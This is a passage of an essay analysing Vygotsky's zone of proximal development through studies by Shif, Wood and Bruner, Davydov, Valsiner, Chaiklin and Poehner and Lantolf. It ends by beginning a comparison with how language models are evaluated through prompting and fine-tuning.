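School entry dates help separate the effects of schooling from those of age, because children born just before the cut-off start school a year earlier than children born a few weeks later. In 1995 Jeffrey Bisanz, Frederick Morrison and Maria Dunn compared kindergarten children with first-graders of almost the same age. Accuracy in mental addition depended mainly on schooling, while understanding that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number depended mainly on age. Teaching can therefore matter much more for one ability than for a closely related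 one. However, the comparison cannot test the strong claim, because the kindergarten children start school the following year.

Evidence on the strong claim has to come from people who never get the teaching. Vygotsky's own example was a child who never hears speech, but later research on deaf children suggests this example is less decisive than he thought. Susan Goldin-Meadow studied deaf children whose hearing parents did not sign to them, and found that they invented gestures and combined them in a consistent order. When schools for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in the late 1970s, the teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, and the pupils created a new sign language among themselves. Some of the structure of language can evidently form without a teacher who already has it. But gestures that a child invents alone at home remain much simpler than the language of a community, so Vygotsky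 was right that a child needs other people, though his example is weaker evidence that the child needs teaching.

### Shif's percentages

Vygotsky's main experimental evidence is the sentence-completion study with "because" and "although", which his collaborator Zhozefina Shif carried out. The experimenter showed a series of pictures and told a story about them that ended in the unfinished sentence, such as "Olya still reads poorly, although...". Afterwards the experimenter talked with the children to find out how far they understood the relationship they had expressed. Vygotsky gives the percentages of correct completions in *The Development of Scientific Concepts in Childhood*, the sixth chapter of his book:

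| Sentence breaks off at | Topic | Grade II | Grade IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | school | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| because | everyday | 59.0 | 81.3 |
| although | school | 21.3 | 79.5 |
| although | everyday | 16.2 | 65.5 |

Second-graders using "because" scored 20.7 points higher on school topics than on everyday ones. By the fourth grade the gap had shrunk to half a point, almost entirely because performance on everyday topics had improved. Vygotsky concluded that learning school concepts had helped the everyday ones develop. In his terms, a school concept forms a zone of proximal development for the everyday concept, which then develops into that zone.

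With "although", the gap grew from 5.1 points to 14. A contributor to an academic mailing list, in a post headed *Mary Had a Little Lamb*, asked how this could fit Vygotsky's conclusion. Vygotsky attributed it to "although" developing two years later than "because". The fourth-grade figures for "although" (79.5 and 65.5) do resemble the second-grade figures for "because" (79.7 and 59.0). If he was right, the gap for "although" should have closed by about the sixth grade. He writes that the two curves eventually merge, but his table stops at the fourth grade.

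The 49.3-point rise in everyday "although" sentences over two years is a bigger difficulty. In the second grade, children were barely better at "although" on school topics than on everyday ones, so school concepts had only a small lead with which to raise everyday ones. School topics may have moved well ahead in the third grade and everyday topics followed, or both may have risen together as the children grew older. The table has no third-grade figures, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

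For a claim about cause, the design has three further weaknesses:

- All the children went to school, so there is no untaught group.
- Shif took the school topics from the second-grade and fourth-grade programmes, which means that the two grades did not necessarily face the same problems.
- Three of the four scores on school topics are close to 80 per cent. If some feature of the test kept scores from going much higher, everyday topics would catch up simply because they had more room to improve.

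The everyday topics cannot stand in for an untaught group either. Vygotsky expected later research to show that everyday concepts are themselves products of informal teaching before school, which would mean that Shif compared two kinds of teaching.

Vygotsky acknowledged some of the study's limitations. It had not compared the social science topics with everyday topics from similar areas of life, and it had lumped together several meanings of "because" that Piaget had handled much better. He also said that his criticisms of Piaget lacked adequate experimental support. That admission is more accurate than his claim earlier in the chapter that the study was an *experimentum crucis*, an experiment that decides between two theories. He added that the hypothesis and the experiment had developed together, so the results did not test a prediction fixed in advance.

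A better test was possible in 1934. One class could have discussed the causes of events in its social science lessons, while a similar class spent the same hours learning dates and names. If the first class alone then improved at finishing sentences about bicycles and cinemas, the discussions would have produced the improvement.

### Writing and arithmetic

Vygotsky also drew on several studies of school subjects, some of them theses by his students in Leningrad. He gives conclusions from them but almost no figures.

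Writing is an exception. Vygotsky reports that at several stages, children's written language lags six to eight years behind their speech. He rejects the idea that writing must repeat the early stages of learning to talk. Two-year-olds talk simply because they lack words and grammar, but schoolchildren who write simply can draw on the same words and grammar they use in conversation. He argues that writing is difficult partly because it lacks the constant prompting of conversation, where speakers answer questions and explain themselves when a listener looks puzzled. Children who write have to imagine both a reader and a reason for writing, and few beginners feel any need to write.

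Vygotsky concluded that the functions behind writing are immature when lessons start, even in classes where the lessons go well. This is reasonable evidence that schools need not wait for a function to mature. But a six-year lag shows only that writing is hard, not that the lessons cause the function to form.

The arithmetic studies compared the order of lessons with the development of a child's understanding. Vygotsky says that the two never matched. Four steps of instruction might change little in how a child thinks about numbers, and then a fifth might make a general principle clear and change how the child learns everything afterwards. Children develop a general idea of the decimal system while learning to write numbers, add and multiply, although no lesson teaches the system as such.

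When a child's understanding jumps suddenly instead of growing a little with each lesson, this suggests that the child contributes something with its own timing. That fits Vygotsky's view that teaching sets off a process which then runs its own course, but a function could also have matured that week. A school could test this by teaching the same course at two speeds, a comparison Vygotsky does not mention. If the jump comes at the fifth step in both classes, although the slower class reaches it months later, the teaching probably triggered it. If it comes at the same age in both, maturation is the better explanation.

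### Developmental teaching

From about 1960, Daniil El'konin, who had worked with Vygotsky in Leningrad, and the psychologist Vasily Davydov ran experimental classes in a Moscow school. They wanted to see what abilities children could develop through lessons that ordinary schools did not offer. They called their approach developmental teaching.

They aimed to teach what Davydov called theoretical thinking, in which a child grasps a general relationship and works out particular cases from it. He thought ordinary schools train the opposite habit of looking at many examples and noticing what they have in common. In his view, psychologists who found that young children could not reason abstractly were mostly seeing the effects of this schooling.

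In the mathematics curriculum, for example, first-graders compare lengths, areas, volumes and weights, and record the results with letters. If one jug holds more water than another, they write A > B. They then make the amounts equal by pouring some out of the first jug or adding some to the second, and write A − C = B or A = B + C. They do all this before they use any numbers.

The children begin to use numbers when they have to compare things they cannot put side by side, such as a shelf in one room and a table in another. They carry something between the rooms, such as a strip of card, and the number is how many times the strip fits. If a strip fits six times along the shelf, a strip twice as long fits three times. The shelf has not changed, so a number must express a relationship between a quantity and a unit. Children who understand this have less trouble with fractions later, because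 a fraction results when the unit does not fit a whole number of times.

The American researcher Jean Schmittau reported in 2004 on a US school that used Davydov's whole three-year elementary curriculum. The lessons were mostly a careful sequence of problems, each of which made the children extend or rethink a method they already had. The children found this very demanding and took most of a year to develop the concentration it required. By the end, Schmittau judged, they understood mathematics better than many American high school and university students.

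Schmittau had no comparison class of similar children taught with ordinary lessons, so the teachers, families or school may partly explain the result. The comparison with older students also depends heavily on which problems a researcher chooses. The study therefore does not show that the curriculum created theoretical thinking in children who would otherwise never have had it.

It does support something more limited, and still important. What seven-year-olds can do in mathematics depends on what schools have taught seven-year-olds. A psychologist who tests pupils from ordinary schools and announces an age limit has found a limit for that kind of schooling. The slow growth of concentration is also interesting, because voluntary attention is one of the functions Vygotsky had in mind and no lesson taught it directly. (The children were, once again, also a year older.)

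### A zone for a class and a zone for an activity

Davydov's ideas shaped a teaching experiment that the Danish psychologist Mariane Hedegaard described in a 1990 chapter. Hedegaard worked with a teacher and followed one class from the third grade to the fifth. The children studied the evolution of animals, the origin of human beings and the history of societies. They first explored a general relationship, such as how a species depends on its surroundings, and drew a simple model of it. They then used the model to investigate particular animals, and changed it when it didn't explain what they found.

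Hedegaard examined observers' records of the lessons for changes in how the children worked. At first the children were interested mainly in the animals. Later they became more interested in principles that would explain many cases, and more critical of what they were studying. Hedegaard concluded that a teacher can build a zone for a whole class, in which children with different abilities take part in the same investigation.

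Like Schmittau's study, this experiment provides limited evidence about cause because it had no comparison class and the person who designed the lessons also judged their effects. It does add a detailed record of the change as it happened, which tests before and after would have missed.

Peg Griffin and Michael Cole went further in 1984 and stopped treating the zone as a property of the child. Valsiner and van der Veer quote Cole's 1985 definition of the zone as "the structure of joint activity" among people who take different amounts of responsibility because they have different expertise. If an adult and a child cook a meal together, the zone is how they divide the work. It changes as the child takes over the chopping, then the timing, then the choice of dish. On this view, the zone can't be found by asking whether the child already had the ability before the cooking began.

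In *The Construction Zone* (1989), Denis Newman, Griffin and Cole describe giving schoolchildren what looked like the same problem in two settings. In a tutorial, a child had cards with pictures of television stars and had to make every possible pair. If the child had no system, the tutor asked how the child could be sure that all the pairs were there, then helped the child check each star in turn. Later, children worked in small groups to mix four household chemicals two at a time. There were six possible pairs, but nobody told the children that they needed a method for finding them all.

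Some groups mixed chemicals more or less at random and started to check systematically only when they began to run out of new combinations. The researchers concluded that the two problems were not really the same, because the adult supplied the goal of finding every pair in the tutorial, while the children in the groups had to discover it. Newman and colleagues also described how teachers treat a child's half-understood action as if it were a step towards the solution. The child places two cards together, the teacher uses them to begin a check, and the child learns afterwards what the move was for.

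These observations make the instructional reading more plausible, because they show how another person could give a child a purpose as well as a missing step. They do not measure how much difference this help makes. A child who learns from the tutorial to look for all the pairs may already have been close to the idea. Even if the zone belongs to the activity rather than to the child, a teacher still needs to know what the child will be able to do afterwards.

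In *Vygotsky's Notion of the ZPD*, Dowling pushes the spatial metaphor close to its limit, describing development as expansion into an area "that currently does not exist". But Dowling also gives the zone an outer boundary, beyond which a student cannot yet learn, and a teacher can use that boundary only if it exists before the lesson.

### The tutor and the pyramid

The instructional reading is a claim about what teaching causes, so it differs from scaffolding, which describes what a tutor does. Many teachers know the instructional reading as scaffolding, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve an adult helping a child with something too hard for the child alone.

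The research began with practical puzzles. Wood (2021) traces an interest in tutoring to Harvard between 1969 and 1972, where Ken Kaye was studying how pairs of toddlers cooperate. Kaye taught one toddler to get a cookie out of a transparent tube by pressing a lever at the bottom, which lifted a cap at the top. Children of 18 months to two years learned this quite easily from an adult.

In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied 30 children aged three, four and five. Each child worked with the same tutor to build a wooden pyramid from 21 blocks. Twenty of the blocks fit together with pegs and holes to make ten pairs, and every two pairs join to make one of five square layers. The last block goes on top. The child therefore has to make 15 constructions, ten for the pairs and five for the layers.

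The child first played freely with the blocks. The tutor then showed the child how to join a pair, or pointed out a pair that the child had already made, and after that left the child to do as much as possible. When the child got stuck, the tutor tried telling before showing. Wood and colleagues described six things that a tutor does:

- get the child interested in the task
- simplify it by taking over some of the steps
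- keep the child working towards the goal
- point out where the child's attempt differs from a correct one
- keep frustration under control
- demonstrate a solution, preferably one the child has partly worked out

The main results appear in an anonymous set of study notes, *child psychology topic 4*:

| | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions made without help | 10% | 50% | over 75% |
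| Success after the tutor showed | 40% | 63% | 80% |
| Success after the tutor told | 18% | 40% | 57% |

The three-year-olds rejected 11 of the tutor's suggestions, while the older children rejected almost none. The tutor spent much of the session coaxing the youngest children back to the task. Four-year-olds mostly needed correction, and five-year-olds mainly wanted someone to confirm that they were right.

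These results show that help works better with older children, and that showing works better than telling at every age. They do not show that tutoring created new abilities, because the researchers compared children of different ages, not tutored children with untutored ones. An assessor could explain the whole table by saying that the older children had more mature functions and so made better use of the help.

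A later experiment comes closer to a test of cause. In 1978 David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton had a tutor teach the pyramid to three- and four-year-olds in one of four ways: with spoken instructions only, with demonstrations only, by switching between the two, or by a rule of giving more specific help after a failure and less after a success. The children taught by the rule did best when they later tried the pyramid alone, so the *kind* of help changed what children could afterwards do by themselves. But they gained skill at one puzzle after one session, which Vygotsky would probably have grouped with learning to type rather than learning to write.

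### Does scaffolding build anything?

Valsiner and van der Veer argue that scaffolding, as originally described, creates no new functions. Suppose a task needs three actions in a row, and the child can do the first and third but not the second. The tutor does the second until the child's ability to do it matures. On this account, the help lets the child complete the task but does not produce the missing ability. Teaching follows the child's development instead of leading it, which was the arrangement Vygotsky objected to.

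If that is correct, scaffolding belongs with the assessment reading. The tutor gives hints as an examiner might, but the goal is a finished pyramid rather than a score.

The argument depends on the word "matures", which is Valsiner and van der Veer's, not Wood's. In the passage they quote from a 1980 chapter, Wood says that the tutor hands over more of the task once the child has "mastered" parts of it, and a child can master them by practising with the tutor. Wood also says there that the tutor's support lets the child's actions take on a more general meaning than the child may have foreseen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tutor only waits for the child to mature.

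Jerome Bruner's view is even harder to reconcile with it. In 1985 he described the tutor as "a vicarious form of consciousness", who controls the task until the child can. He thought this lets the child take in knowledge from outside and turn it into a tool for controlling his or her own actions. Valsiner and van der Veer quote this as further support for their criticism, but it reads more naturally as a claim that the child's control grows out of the tutor's, which is close to Vygotsky's idea that two people share a function before one of them has it alone.

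Some textbooks go well beyond Bruner. A course text from Alison, an online learning company, uses scaffolding to explain that for Vygotsky a person can become competent alone *only* if they have first succeeded through assisted learning. Nothing in the pyramid studies supports this strong claim, and many children could no doubt work out the pyramid alone, given enough time.

Valsiner and van der Veer make a narrower point that these replies do not answer. They accept that a tutor's help may affect functions that are still emerging, but say that the theory of scaffolding cannot describe how. The list of six things supports them, since every item describes what the tutor does rather than what changes in the child. Griffin and Cole made the related objection that scaffolding leaves little room for the child's creativity. The tutor knows from the start what the finished pyramid looks like, and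 a child who built a bridge instead would be off task.

More recent writers have mostly sided with the critics. Peter Smagorinsky argued in 2018 that teachers who equate the zone with scaffolding reduce a theory of long-term development to a way of helping students with immediate tasks. Jun Xi and James Lantolf argued similarly in 2021 that completing a task is different from developing. However, Anna Shvarts and Arthur Bakker showed in 2019 that the scaffolding metaphor has roots in the work of Vygotsky, Luria and the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, so it is less foreign to Vygotsky's thinking than the critics imply.

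The critics are right that the two ideas differ, but that does not mean scaffolding never helps a new function form. The same six kinds of help could occur in an hour with wooden blocks or in two years of writing lessons. Whether a new function forms probably depends more on what the child is learning, and for how long, than on whether the help counts as scaffolding.

### Was the function there all along?

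The main objection to the instructional reading, which applies to all these studies, is that a gain after teaching does not show that the function was absent before. If a child fails in September, has a year of lessons and succeeds in June, an assessor can argue that the function was already there in September but too weak to detect, and that the lessons strengthened it or gave the child a reason to use it.

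Valsiner and van der Veer explain why this is hard to settle. Researchers cannot watch a function forming, so they can only compare what a child does at one time with what the same child does later and infer what happened in between. Each child also has only one history, so once a girl has learned to read with her grandmother's help, nobody can find out what she would have done without it.

The best available answer is to use the assessor's own method before the teaching starts. Researchers would test the children alone and also with the full range of hints and demonstrations. They would then teach half of them, chosen at random, and repeat both tests with everyone, using new problems so that the children could not rely on memory alone. Imagine that beforehand only two children in each group of 20 can solve the problems even with the most explicit help. A year later, 15 of the taught children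 can do so with a few hints, but only three of the untaught children can. Age cannot explain the difference, because the untaught children are also a year older. And because the first assisted test included the most explicit help, it should have revealed a function that was already maturing.

None of the studies described above did all of this. The 1978 pyramid experiment had comparison groups but used a puzzle. The long teaching experiments studied the right kind of ability but had no comparison groups.

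Even after a perfect result, the assessor could still correctly reply that the taught children must have had *something* in September, or they could not have learned. But this reply changes the assessor's claim. Vygotsky's child who never hears speech has every natural disposition to speak and still does not speak. If a disposition to learn a function counts as having it, then every successful lesson proves that the function was already there, and no result could count against the assessment reading.

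The instructional claim needs a similarly strict test. A result of fifteen children against three would show that teaching had an effect within a year. To defend the strong claim, the researchers would have to withhold that teaching from the second group for several more years and then retest those children, which few parents would agree to. If the untaught children had caught up by then, the teaching would only have made the same development happen earlier.

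## Whether one zone can be both measured and created

The best experiment on the instructional reading would have to begin with an assessor's test, so it would need a way to measure a zone without changing it. In 1985 Jaan Valsiner argued that no such method exists. By 1993 psychologists had added two more arguments against treating the zone as both measurable and created. Others have since tried to show that one concept can serve both assessment and instruction.

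### A test that teaches

Valsiner made his argument in a chapter on preventing accidents to children, in a passage that Valsiner and van der Veer later quoted at length. His example is a child whose grandmother finds out whether the child can learn to read by teaching the child to read. The argument has four steps:

1. A child's zone contains everything the child could achieve next with *any* kind of help.
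2. The only way to find out whether something is in the zone is to help the child do it.
3. A child who succeeds with help has learned the thing.
4. Nobody can learn the same thing for the first time twice.

A grandmother who teaches a child to read shows that reading was in the child's zone with her help. But nobody can then discover whether the child would also have learned from a parent or a teacher who used other methods. Valsiner concluded that the full extent of a zone is "in principle empirically unverifiable".

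Like an assessor, he believed the zone was there before the grandmother started, and he described it as a set of possibilities. He also thought these possibilities depend on what the people around a child allow and encourage. For example, a child whose parents lock away the knives and hand over a wooden spoon will probably learn to stir before learning to chop.

A defender of measurement would deny the first step, because Vygotsky's examiner reported only the level a child reached with certain kinds of help. Each kind of help then has its own zone, as with hint counts. Van der Veer, Miedema and Wardekker remark in *Vrijheid in gebondenheid* ("Freedom in restraint") that neither Valsiner's concept of the zone nor that of his critics matches Vygotsky's original.

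The third step of Valsiner's argument is doubtful for small tasks. Adding six and five with the help of counters does not teach a child to add, so the examiner can try another kind of help the next day with seven and four. If half the children get the two kinds of help in the opposite order, the examiner can also see how much the first session affected the second. The argument is strong for the large changes that interested Vygotsky, such as learning to read, because a child who has learned to read one book can read others.

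Another reply is to compare groups of similar children. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 children who can't read to grandmothers and another 100 to teachers, and 60 learn with the grandmothers but only 50 with the teachers. The researchers can conclude that the grandmothers' methods work for more children of this kind, but they can't tell how many of the 40 children who failed with a grandmother would have learned with a teacher. It could be none, if teachers succeed only with children whom grandmothers could also have taught, or all 40, if the two methods mostly suit different children.

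The researchers can send those 40 children to a teacher, an option Valsiner's argument overlooks. These children haven't learned to read yet, so they can still learn for the first time, though they may have picked up something from the grandmothers. The 60 who did learn can't be tested this way with another helper. For them, the comparison gives an estimate of how similar children would have done with a teacher, but it can't show how any one child would have done. That estimate is good enough for deciding how to train teachers, but less useful to an examiner who has to report on one pupil.

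### Forecasting something new

Valsiner and van der Veer's own objection concerns Vygotsky's use of what a child can do with help to predict what the child will later do alone. Vygotsky believed that development runs through crises, at birth and at around one, three, seven, thirteen and seventeen. During a crisis, he wrote, the child loses earlier achievements more than gaining new ones, and the child's functions then reorganise into a new structure. For example, he said that young children think by remembering, whereas adolescents remember by thinking. If he was right, an adolescent's memory differs from a seven-year-old's in kind as well as in strength.

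Valsiner and van der Veer see a conflict between this theory and the forecast. The argument runs as follows:

1. Development produces functions of a new kind.
2. A test with help shows a function that child and helper exercise together now.
3. The forecast is sound only if the child later has that same function alone.

If all three are true, the forecast fails whenever real development takes place, because it can succeed only if nothing new forms and development is a "mere transposition" of a function from two people to one. Van der Veer, in *Demystifying Vygotsky's concept of the zone of proximal development*, likewise argues that the version of the zone derived from intelligence testing had implications that conflicted with the rest of Vygotsky's work.

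The third premise is the one to deny, because a performance with help could be a reliable sign of a later function without being an early version of it. Similarly, a loose milk tooth is a good sign that a permanent tooth is coming, though the two are different teeth. Dentists can make this forecast because they have seen the same thing happen in many children. To predict a function that is new to a child, a psychologist would need similar records from other children, showing which assisted performances at six usually come before which new functions at eight.

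Vygotsky had no such records. His comparison of IQ and zone size followed children's scores, not the formation of particular functions. The objection therefore counts against his confidence that the assisted performance itself shows what comes next, though it doesn't make forecasting impossible. It also suggests that forecasts will be least reliable across a crisis such as the one at seven, when many children start school and teachers would most like a forecast.

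### The examiner and the people at home

Ignjatović-Savić points out that an examiner may be more or less skilled than the adults in a child's life. If a child's progress depends on the help the child gets, and the examiner's help differs from the everyday kind, then a forecast based on the examiner's session can be wrong even if the session went perfectly.

Poehner and Lantolf (2021), in *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic*, describe a related difficulty that van der Veer and Valsiner raised in 1991. A four-year-old with a mental age of four and a half reaches the level of a seven-year-old when given hints. The zone is two and a half years, so the child should reach the seven-year-old level alone in two and a half years. But people will go on helping the child, who by the age of five may already get well beyond that level with help. The forecast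 will probably be too low if the helpers are good and too high if they are poor.

A defender would say that the test predicts what would happen if the child kept getting help like the examiner's, not what *will* happen. Ignjatović-Savić could agree with much of this, having noted that if a child grew up with only one person, a forecast based on watching the two of them would be nearly accurate. For other children, Ignjatović-Savić looked to the typical, predominant interaction in the child's life. It isn't obvious how to identify that interaction, since half an hour a week with a speech therapist may matter more to a child who stammers than thirty hours with a grandfather.

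Ignjatović-Savić's research group in Belgrade also warned that not everything an adult and child do together helps the child develop. The group distinguished activities the child has outgrown, activities in the zone of proximal development, and activities still out of reach, and thought a single session could contain all three. An observer would have to sort these activities before using the session to predict anything.

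Of the three arguments, this one is the least damaging to a combined reading. Its premises are that psychologists can study the zone and that the help children get shapes their development. It counts only against the idea that a parent can learn from one examiner's score how the child will develop.

### Chaiklin's two zones

Chaiklin (2003), in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, accommodates both measurement and development by distinguishing two zones. The *objective* zone consists of the functions that children in a given society must form during one age period to enter the next. It is objective in that it doesn't belong to any particular child. For schoolchildren in a society like ours, it includes reasoning with academic concepts. The *subjective* zone is how far one child has come in forming those functions.

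An examiner can study the subjective zone by working with the child. Chaiklin holds that this interaction reveals maturing functions but does not create them. He attributes their development to a tension between what the child can do, what the child wants and what the surroundings demand.

The instructional reading can still be partly right. Societies built schools, and schools made it necessary for every child to master reasoning with academic concepts. So teaching, as a historical institution, helped create the objective zone, even if no examiner creates a child's subjective zone during a test. In a society without schools, children would have a different objective zone.

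The distinction also helps with the earlier objections. The examiner only needs to find out whether certain functions have started to form, so there is no need to try every possible helper. Older children have already formed the functions in the objective zone, so researchers can study those functions in them before a younger child develops them.

But Chaiklin's account fits Vygotsky's assessment passages much better than his essay on teaching. A demand to master academic concepts does little for a child unless somebody teaches those concepts. Chaiklin could reply that lessons are part of the surroundings that create the demand. That seems reasonable, but it makes teaching a cause of development again. His account then differs from the instructional reading only in when that cause operates. A half-hour test reveals functions that years of lessons and family life have already helped to form.

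Using the objective zone also poses a practical difficulty, because a psychologist needs to know which functions each age period requires, and different schools may require different ones. The children in Davydov's mathematics classes had to reason about relations between quantities before they used numbers, while pupils elsewhere were learning to count. It is hard to say whether Davydov's pupils had a different objective zone or only a different route through the same one.

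### Assessment and teaching as one activity

James Lantolf and Matthew Poehner, who study second-language learning, reject the choice between measuring the zone and creating it. Poehner (2023), in *A bridge too far?*, compares assessment and teaching to night and day, which differ but make sense only as parts of one 24-hour cycle. An examiner who gives hints is doing a special kind of teaching, and a teacher can use the learner's response to decide what to teach next. Poehner, Davin and Lantolf (2016) treat teaching as an inherent part of all assessment, whatever its purpose.

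Some accounts of the zone still separate measuring it from creating it. Poehner says that help during an assessment is meant to identify the zone, not to raise the learner's score. *Realizing the ZPD in Second Language Education* uses "dynamic assessment" for interaction that diagnoses maturing abilities and "mediated development" for interaction that fosters them.

Measuring a zone and creating it are easier to reconcile than the talk of night and day may suggest. A physiotherapist who bends a patient's knee to see how far it will go is also exercising it. The angle describes the knee that afternoon, and weeks of bending will change it. The same session can both measure and treat the knee, provided that one bend changes it only a little. Valsiner's example of the grandmother doesn't meet this condition, because her test lasted until the child could read.

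The main attempt to put this view to work is in the 2021 paper. To the complaint that nobody can watch a function forming, Poehner and Lantolf reply that the kind of help a learner needs offers a glimpse of the future. They use a 1992 dissertation by Aljaafreh, who helped three learners of English to correct their own essays. His help went from asking learners to look for errors before the session, through pointing to the sentence with the mistake, to giving the correct form and examples of its use. He then graded each learner's response:

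- level 1: does not notice or correct the error, even with help
- level 2: notices it but can't correct it, even with explicit help
- level 3: corrects it with explicit help
- level 4: corrects it after a slight hint
- level 5: corrects it without help

A learner called N was at level 4 or 5 with articles, averaging 4.3, and much lower with tenses. Poehner and Lantolf predict that he will soon control articles but not tenses. His unaided writing might suggest that he was equally far from mastering both, because he made errors with each.

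The idea is sensible, but N's results are weak evidence for it. For tenses, the paper lists levels of 3, 1, 4 and 1 over four weeks and gives the average as 2.6, when it is 2.25. The order matters more than the average. In week 3 the tutor took 14 steps over one tense error and ended by giving examples of correct use, yet N corrected another that same week as soon as the two sat down together. In week 4 the tutor had to supply the answer again. N may have learned something in the first session of week 3 and soon forgotten it, or the errors may not have been equally hard. Either way, a forecast made from any one of these sessions could have been badly wrong. The paper doesn't report whether N went on to master articles first, and it says that further research will have to verify the proposal.

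They answer the argument from novelty with an example from Spanish lessons. Spanish has two past tenses where English often uses one. The preterite presents an action as complete (*caminó*, "she walked"), and the imperfect presents it as going on (*caminaba*, "she was walking"). In a 2008 study by Yáñez-Prieto, third-year students at an American university learned this distinction, read a one-page story in which Julio Cortázar plays with the two tenses, and wrote their own stories. A student called Emma wrote about the evening she learned her mother was seriously ill. She described the family's silent dinner in the imperfect, even where a reader would expect the preterite, so that the reader would feel present as it happened.

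Poehner and Lantolf therefore propose that the zone has two components: a reproductive one, in which a learner adopts the normal use of a form ("transposition"), and a transformative one, in which the learner does something new with it. Emma could not have bent the rules for effect without first controlling them, so each component depends on the other. Poehner and Lantolf say that their proposal goes beyond anything Vygotsky wrote about the zone, and that they don't yet know how a test would account for both components.

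The proposal gives Valsiner and van der Veer much of what they wanted. A test with hints might have shown that Emma would soon control the two tenses, but not that she would use them to describe a silent dinner. But the proposal addresses a milder problem than the one they raised. Emma found a new use for a piece of grammar after Cortázar had shown her that writers do such things. She did not form a new kind of psychological function, and the paper gives no example of a test that predicted one.

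Veresov (2017), in *ZBR and ZPD*, tries to reconcile the readings in another way. He argues that tasks only *identify* a child's levels of development, as a map shows where you are without putting you there. Yet he also says that the zone does not exist until the child begins to interact with an adult or a more developed peer, because new functions exist at first only between people. The two statements are compatible if that interaction began long before the test. If it begins with the test, the comparison with a map fails, because the zone did not exist before the test.

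### A narrow term or a loose one

Chaiklin would also reserve the term "zone of proximal development" for work that has a theory of development, meaning an account of which functions are forming, how they relate to one another and what the child needs to reach the next age period. He argues that understanding Vygotsky's zone requires first understanding what Vygotsky meant by development, and that a dictionary definition is not enough.

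His reason is a good one. Someone who reports that a pupil can solve a problem with two hints is describing a performance. Calling this a zone of proximal *development* also claims that something in the pupil is developing and will soon support solo performance. That claim has no support without a theory of what is developing. As early as 1984, the psychologist James Wertsch worried that people were applying the term so "loosely and indiscriminately" that it might lose its power to explain anything.

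One argument for using the term more loosely is that Vygotsky was not strict about it himself. He wrote that play creates a zone, and that a school concept forms a zone for an everyday concept. *ZPD Mundane and Magical* (2018) contrasts passages in which he treats the zone as a property of individuals with passages in which people create zones through joint activity in daily life. Zaretsky (2024), in *Zone of Proximal Development*, points out that Vygotsky allowed the idea to cover the development of the whole personality, and describes how it has spread to work with adults. The English psychotherapist Stiles, for example, holds that therapists should work within a client's zone and that their main mistake is to go beyond it. Therapists can find this advice useful without any theory of age periods.

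Vygotsky's own use of the term makes it hard to insist that only one meaning is correct. But Chaiklin's demand for theory is still fair when someone uses the term to support a prediction. A therapist who uses it as a reminder not to push a client too far needs very little theory, while a psychologist who tells a school that a pupil's wide zone predicts rapid progress needs much more. Without that theory, the psychologist should report only what the pupil did and with which help.

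### One hint, then success alone

Suppose an examiner tells a six-year-old girl that there are nine children and six chairs, and asks how many more children there are than chairs. She answers "nine". The examiner says, "Imagine that every child tries to sit down", and she says "three". The examiner then tells her that there are eleven dogs and seven bones, and asks how many more dogs there are than bones. She says "four" without help.

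An assessor will notice that the examiner did little and that the girl did the subtraction, or the counting, herself. Since she then solved a new problem alone, she could probably do this kind of sum already and had misunderstood the words "how many more". If so, the hint revealed an ability that had already matured rather than one that was still developing.

Someone who holds the instructional reading may agree that little developed in those two minutes. If the examiner taught her anything, it was a way to picture a comparison, and Vygotsky thought that development is only beginning when a child learns such a thing. The psychologist Galina Zuckerman, whose work Zaretsky describes, would deny that this was a zone at all. In Zuckerman's view, a zone arises only when an adult generates and supports a child's own initiative, but here the examiner decided what to ask and when to help.

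Valsiner would point out that the examiner can no longer find out whether counters or a drawing would have worked as a first hint on this kind of problem. The argument from novelty has little force here, because the girl did alone just what she had done a moment earlier with help. Ignjatović-Savić would ask whether anyone at home or at school gives hints like this one. If people there mostly tell her the answer, her quick response to the examiner may not predict her next school report well.

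Chaiklin would ask which function of the next age period the chairs relate to. If the examiner had no answer, Chaiklin would call the episode assisted instruction and not describe it in terms of the zone. On Poehner and Lantolf's approach, if she succeeds alone after one slight hint, she is close to independence, or already there, and the hint both taught her and helped the examiner find this out. They might also ask her to make up her own problem, to see whether she can do something new with the idea.

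Most of these people could accept one another's descriptions of what happened, but they disagree about what to call it and what to expect next. Zaretsky reports that Pyotr Galperin and Daniil El'konin made a similar point about the zone in general. They accepted as fact that children can do more with help, but said Piaget could explain this as well as Vygotsky could, so tests alone cannot show whether teaching leads development or follows it.

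A researcher could at least find out whether the hint made a difference by giving it to a random half of the children who get the chairs wrong and letting the rest try again without it, before everyone does the dogs and bones. That would not show how the hint helped. If children do as well with a plainer wording of the question as they do with the hint, they had probably misunderstood the original question.

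Galperin preferred to teach an ability deliberately and then see what changed. In experiments in the early 1960s, five-year-olds saw two identical bottles with water at the same level. An adult then turned one upside down, which made its water stand higher. Untaught children said that this bottle now held more. Children whom Galperin's group had taught to measure different properties of objects, each in its own units, said that it only *looked* like more, because nobody had added any water or poured any out. Zaretsky calls these perhaps the most convincing experiments on how teaching leads to development, though he gives no figures for them. The taught children had taken a course of lessons rather than received one hint, and they applied what they had learned to a question unlike the measuring tasks. The girl with the chairs has so far only solved a second problem of the same kind.

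## Defining a language model's ability by the help it is given

A psychologist can report what a child did and what help the child had without a theory of development. An evaluator can do the same for a language model, and some researchers now define a model's ability roughly in terms of what it does and the help it is given.

### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions) set by training, and on the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue.

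People can improve a model's performance by changing the prompt, for instance by putting a few solved problems before the one they want solved. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change and the effect ends with the prompt. People can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the effect lasts. "Elicitation" covers both methods, along with anything else meant to bring out a model's best performance.

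Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so an evaluator can ask the same model the same question again with different help. Valsiner's grandmother couldn't do this once the child could read, because the child had changed.

### Why evaluators distrust a single score

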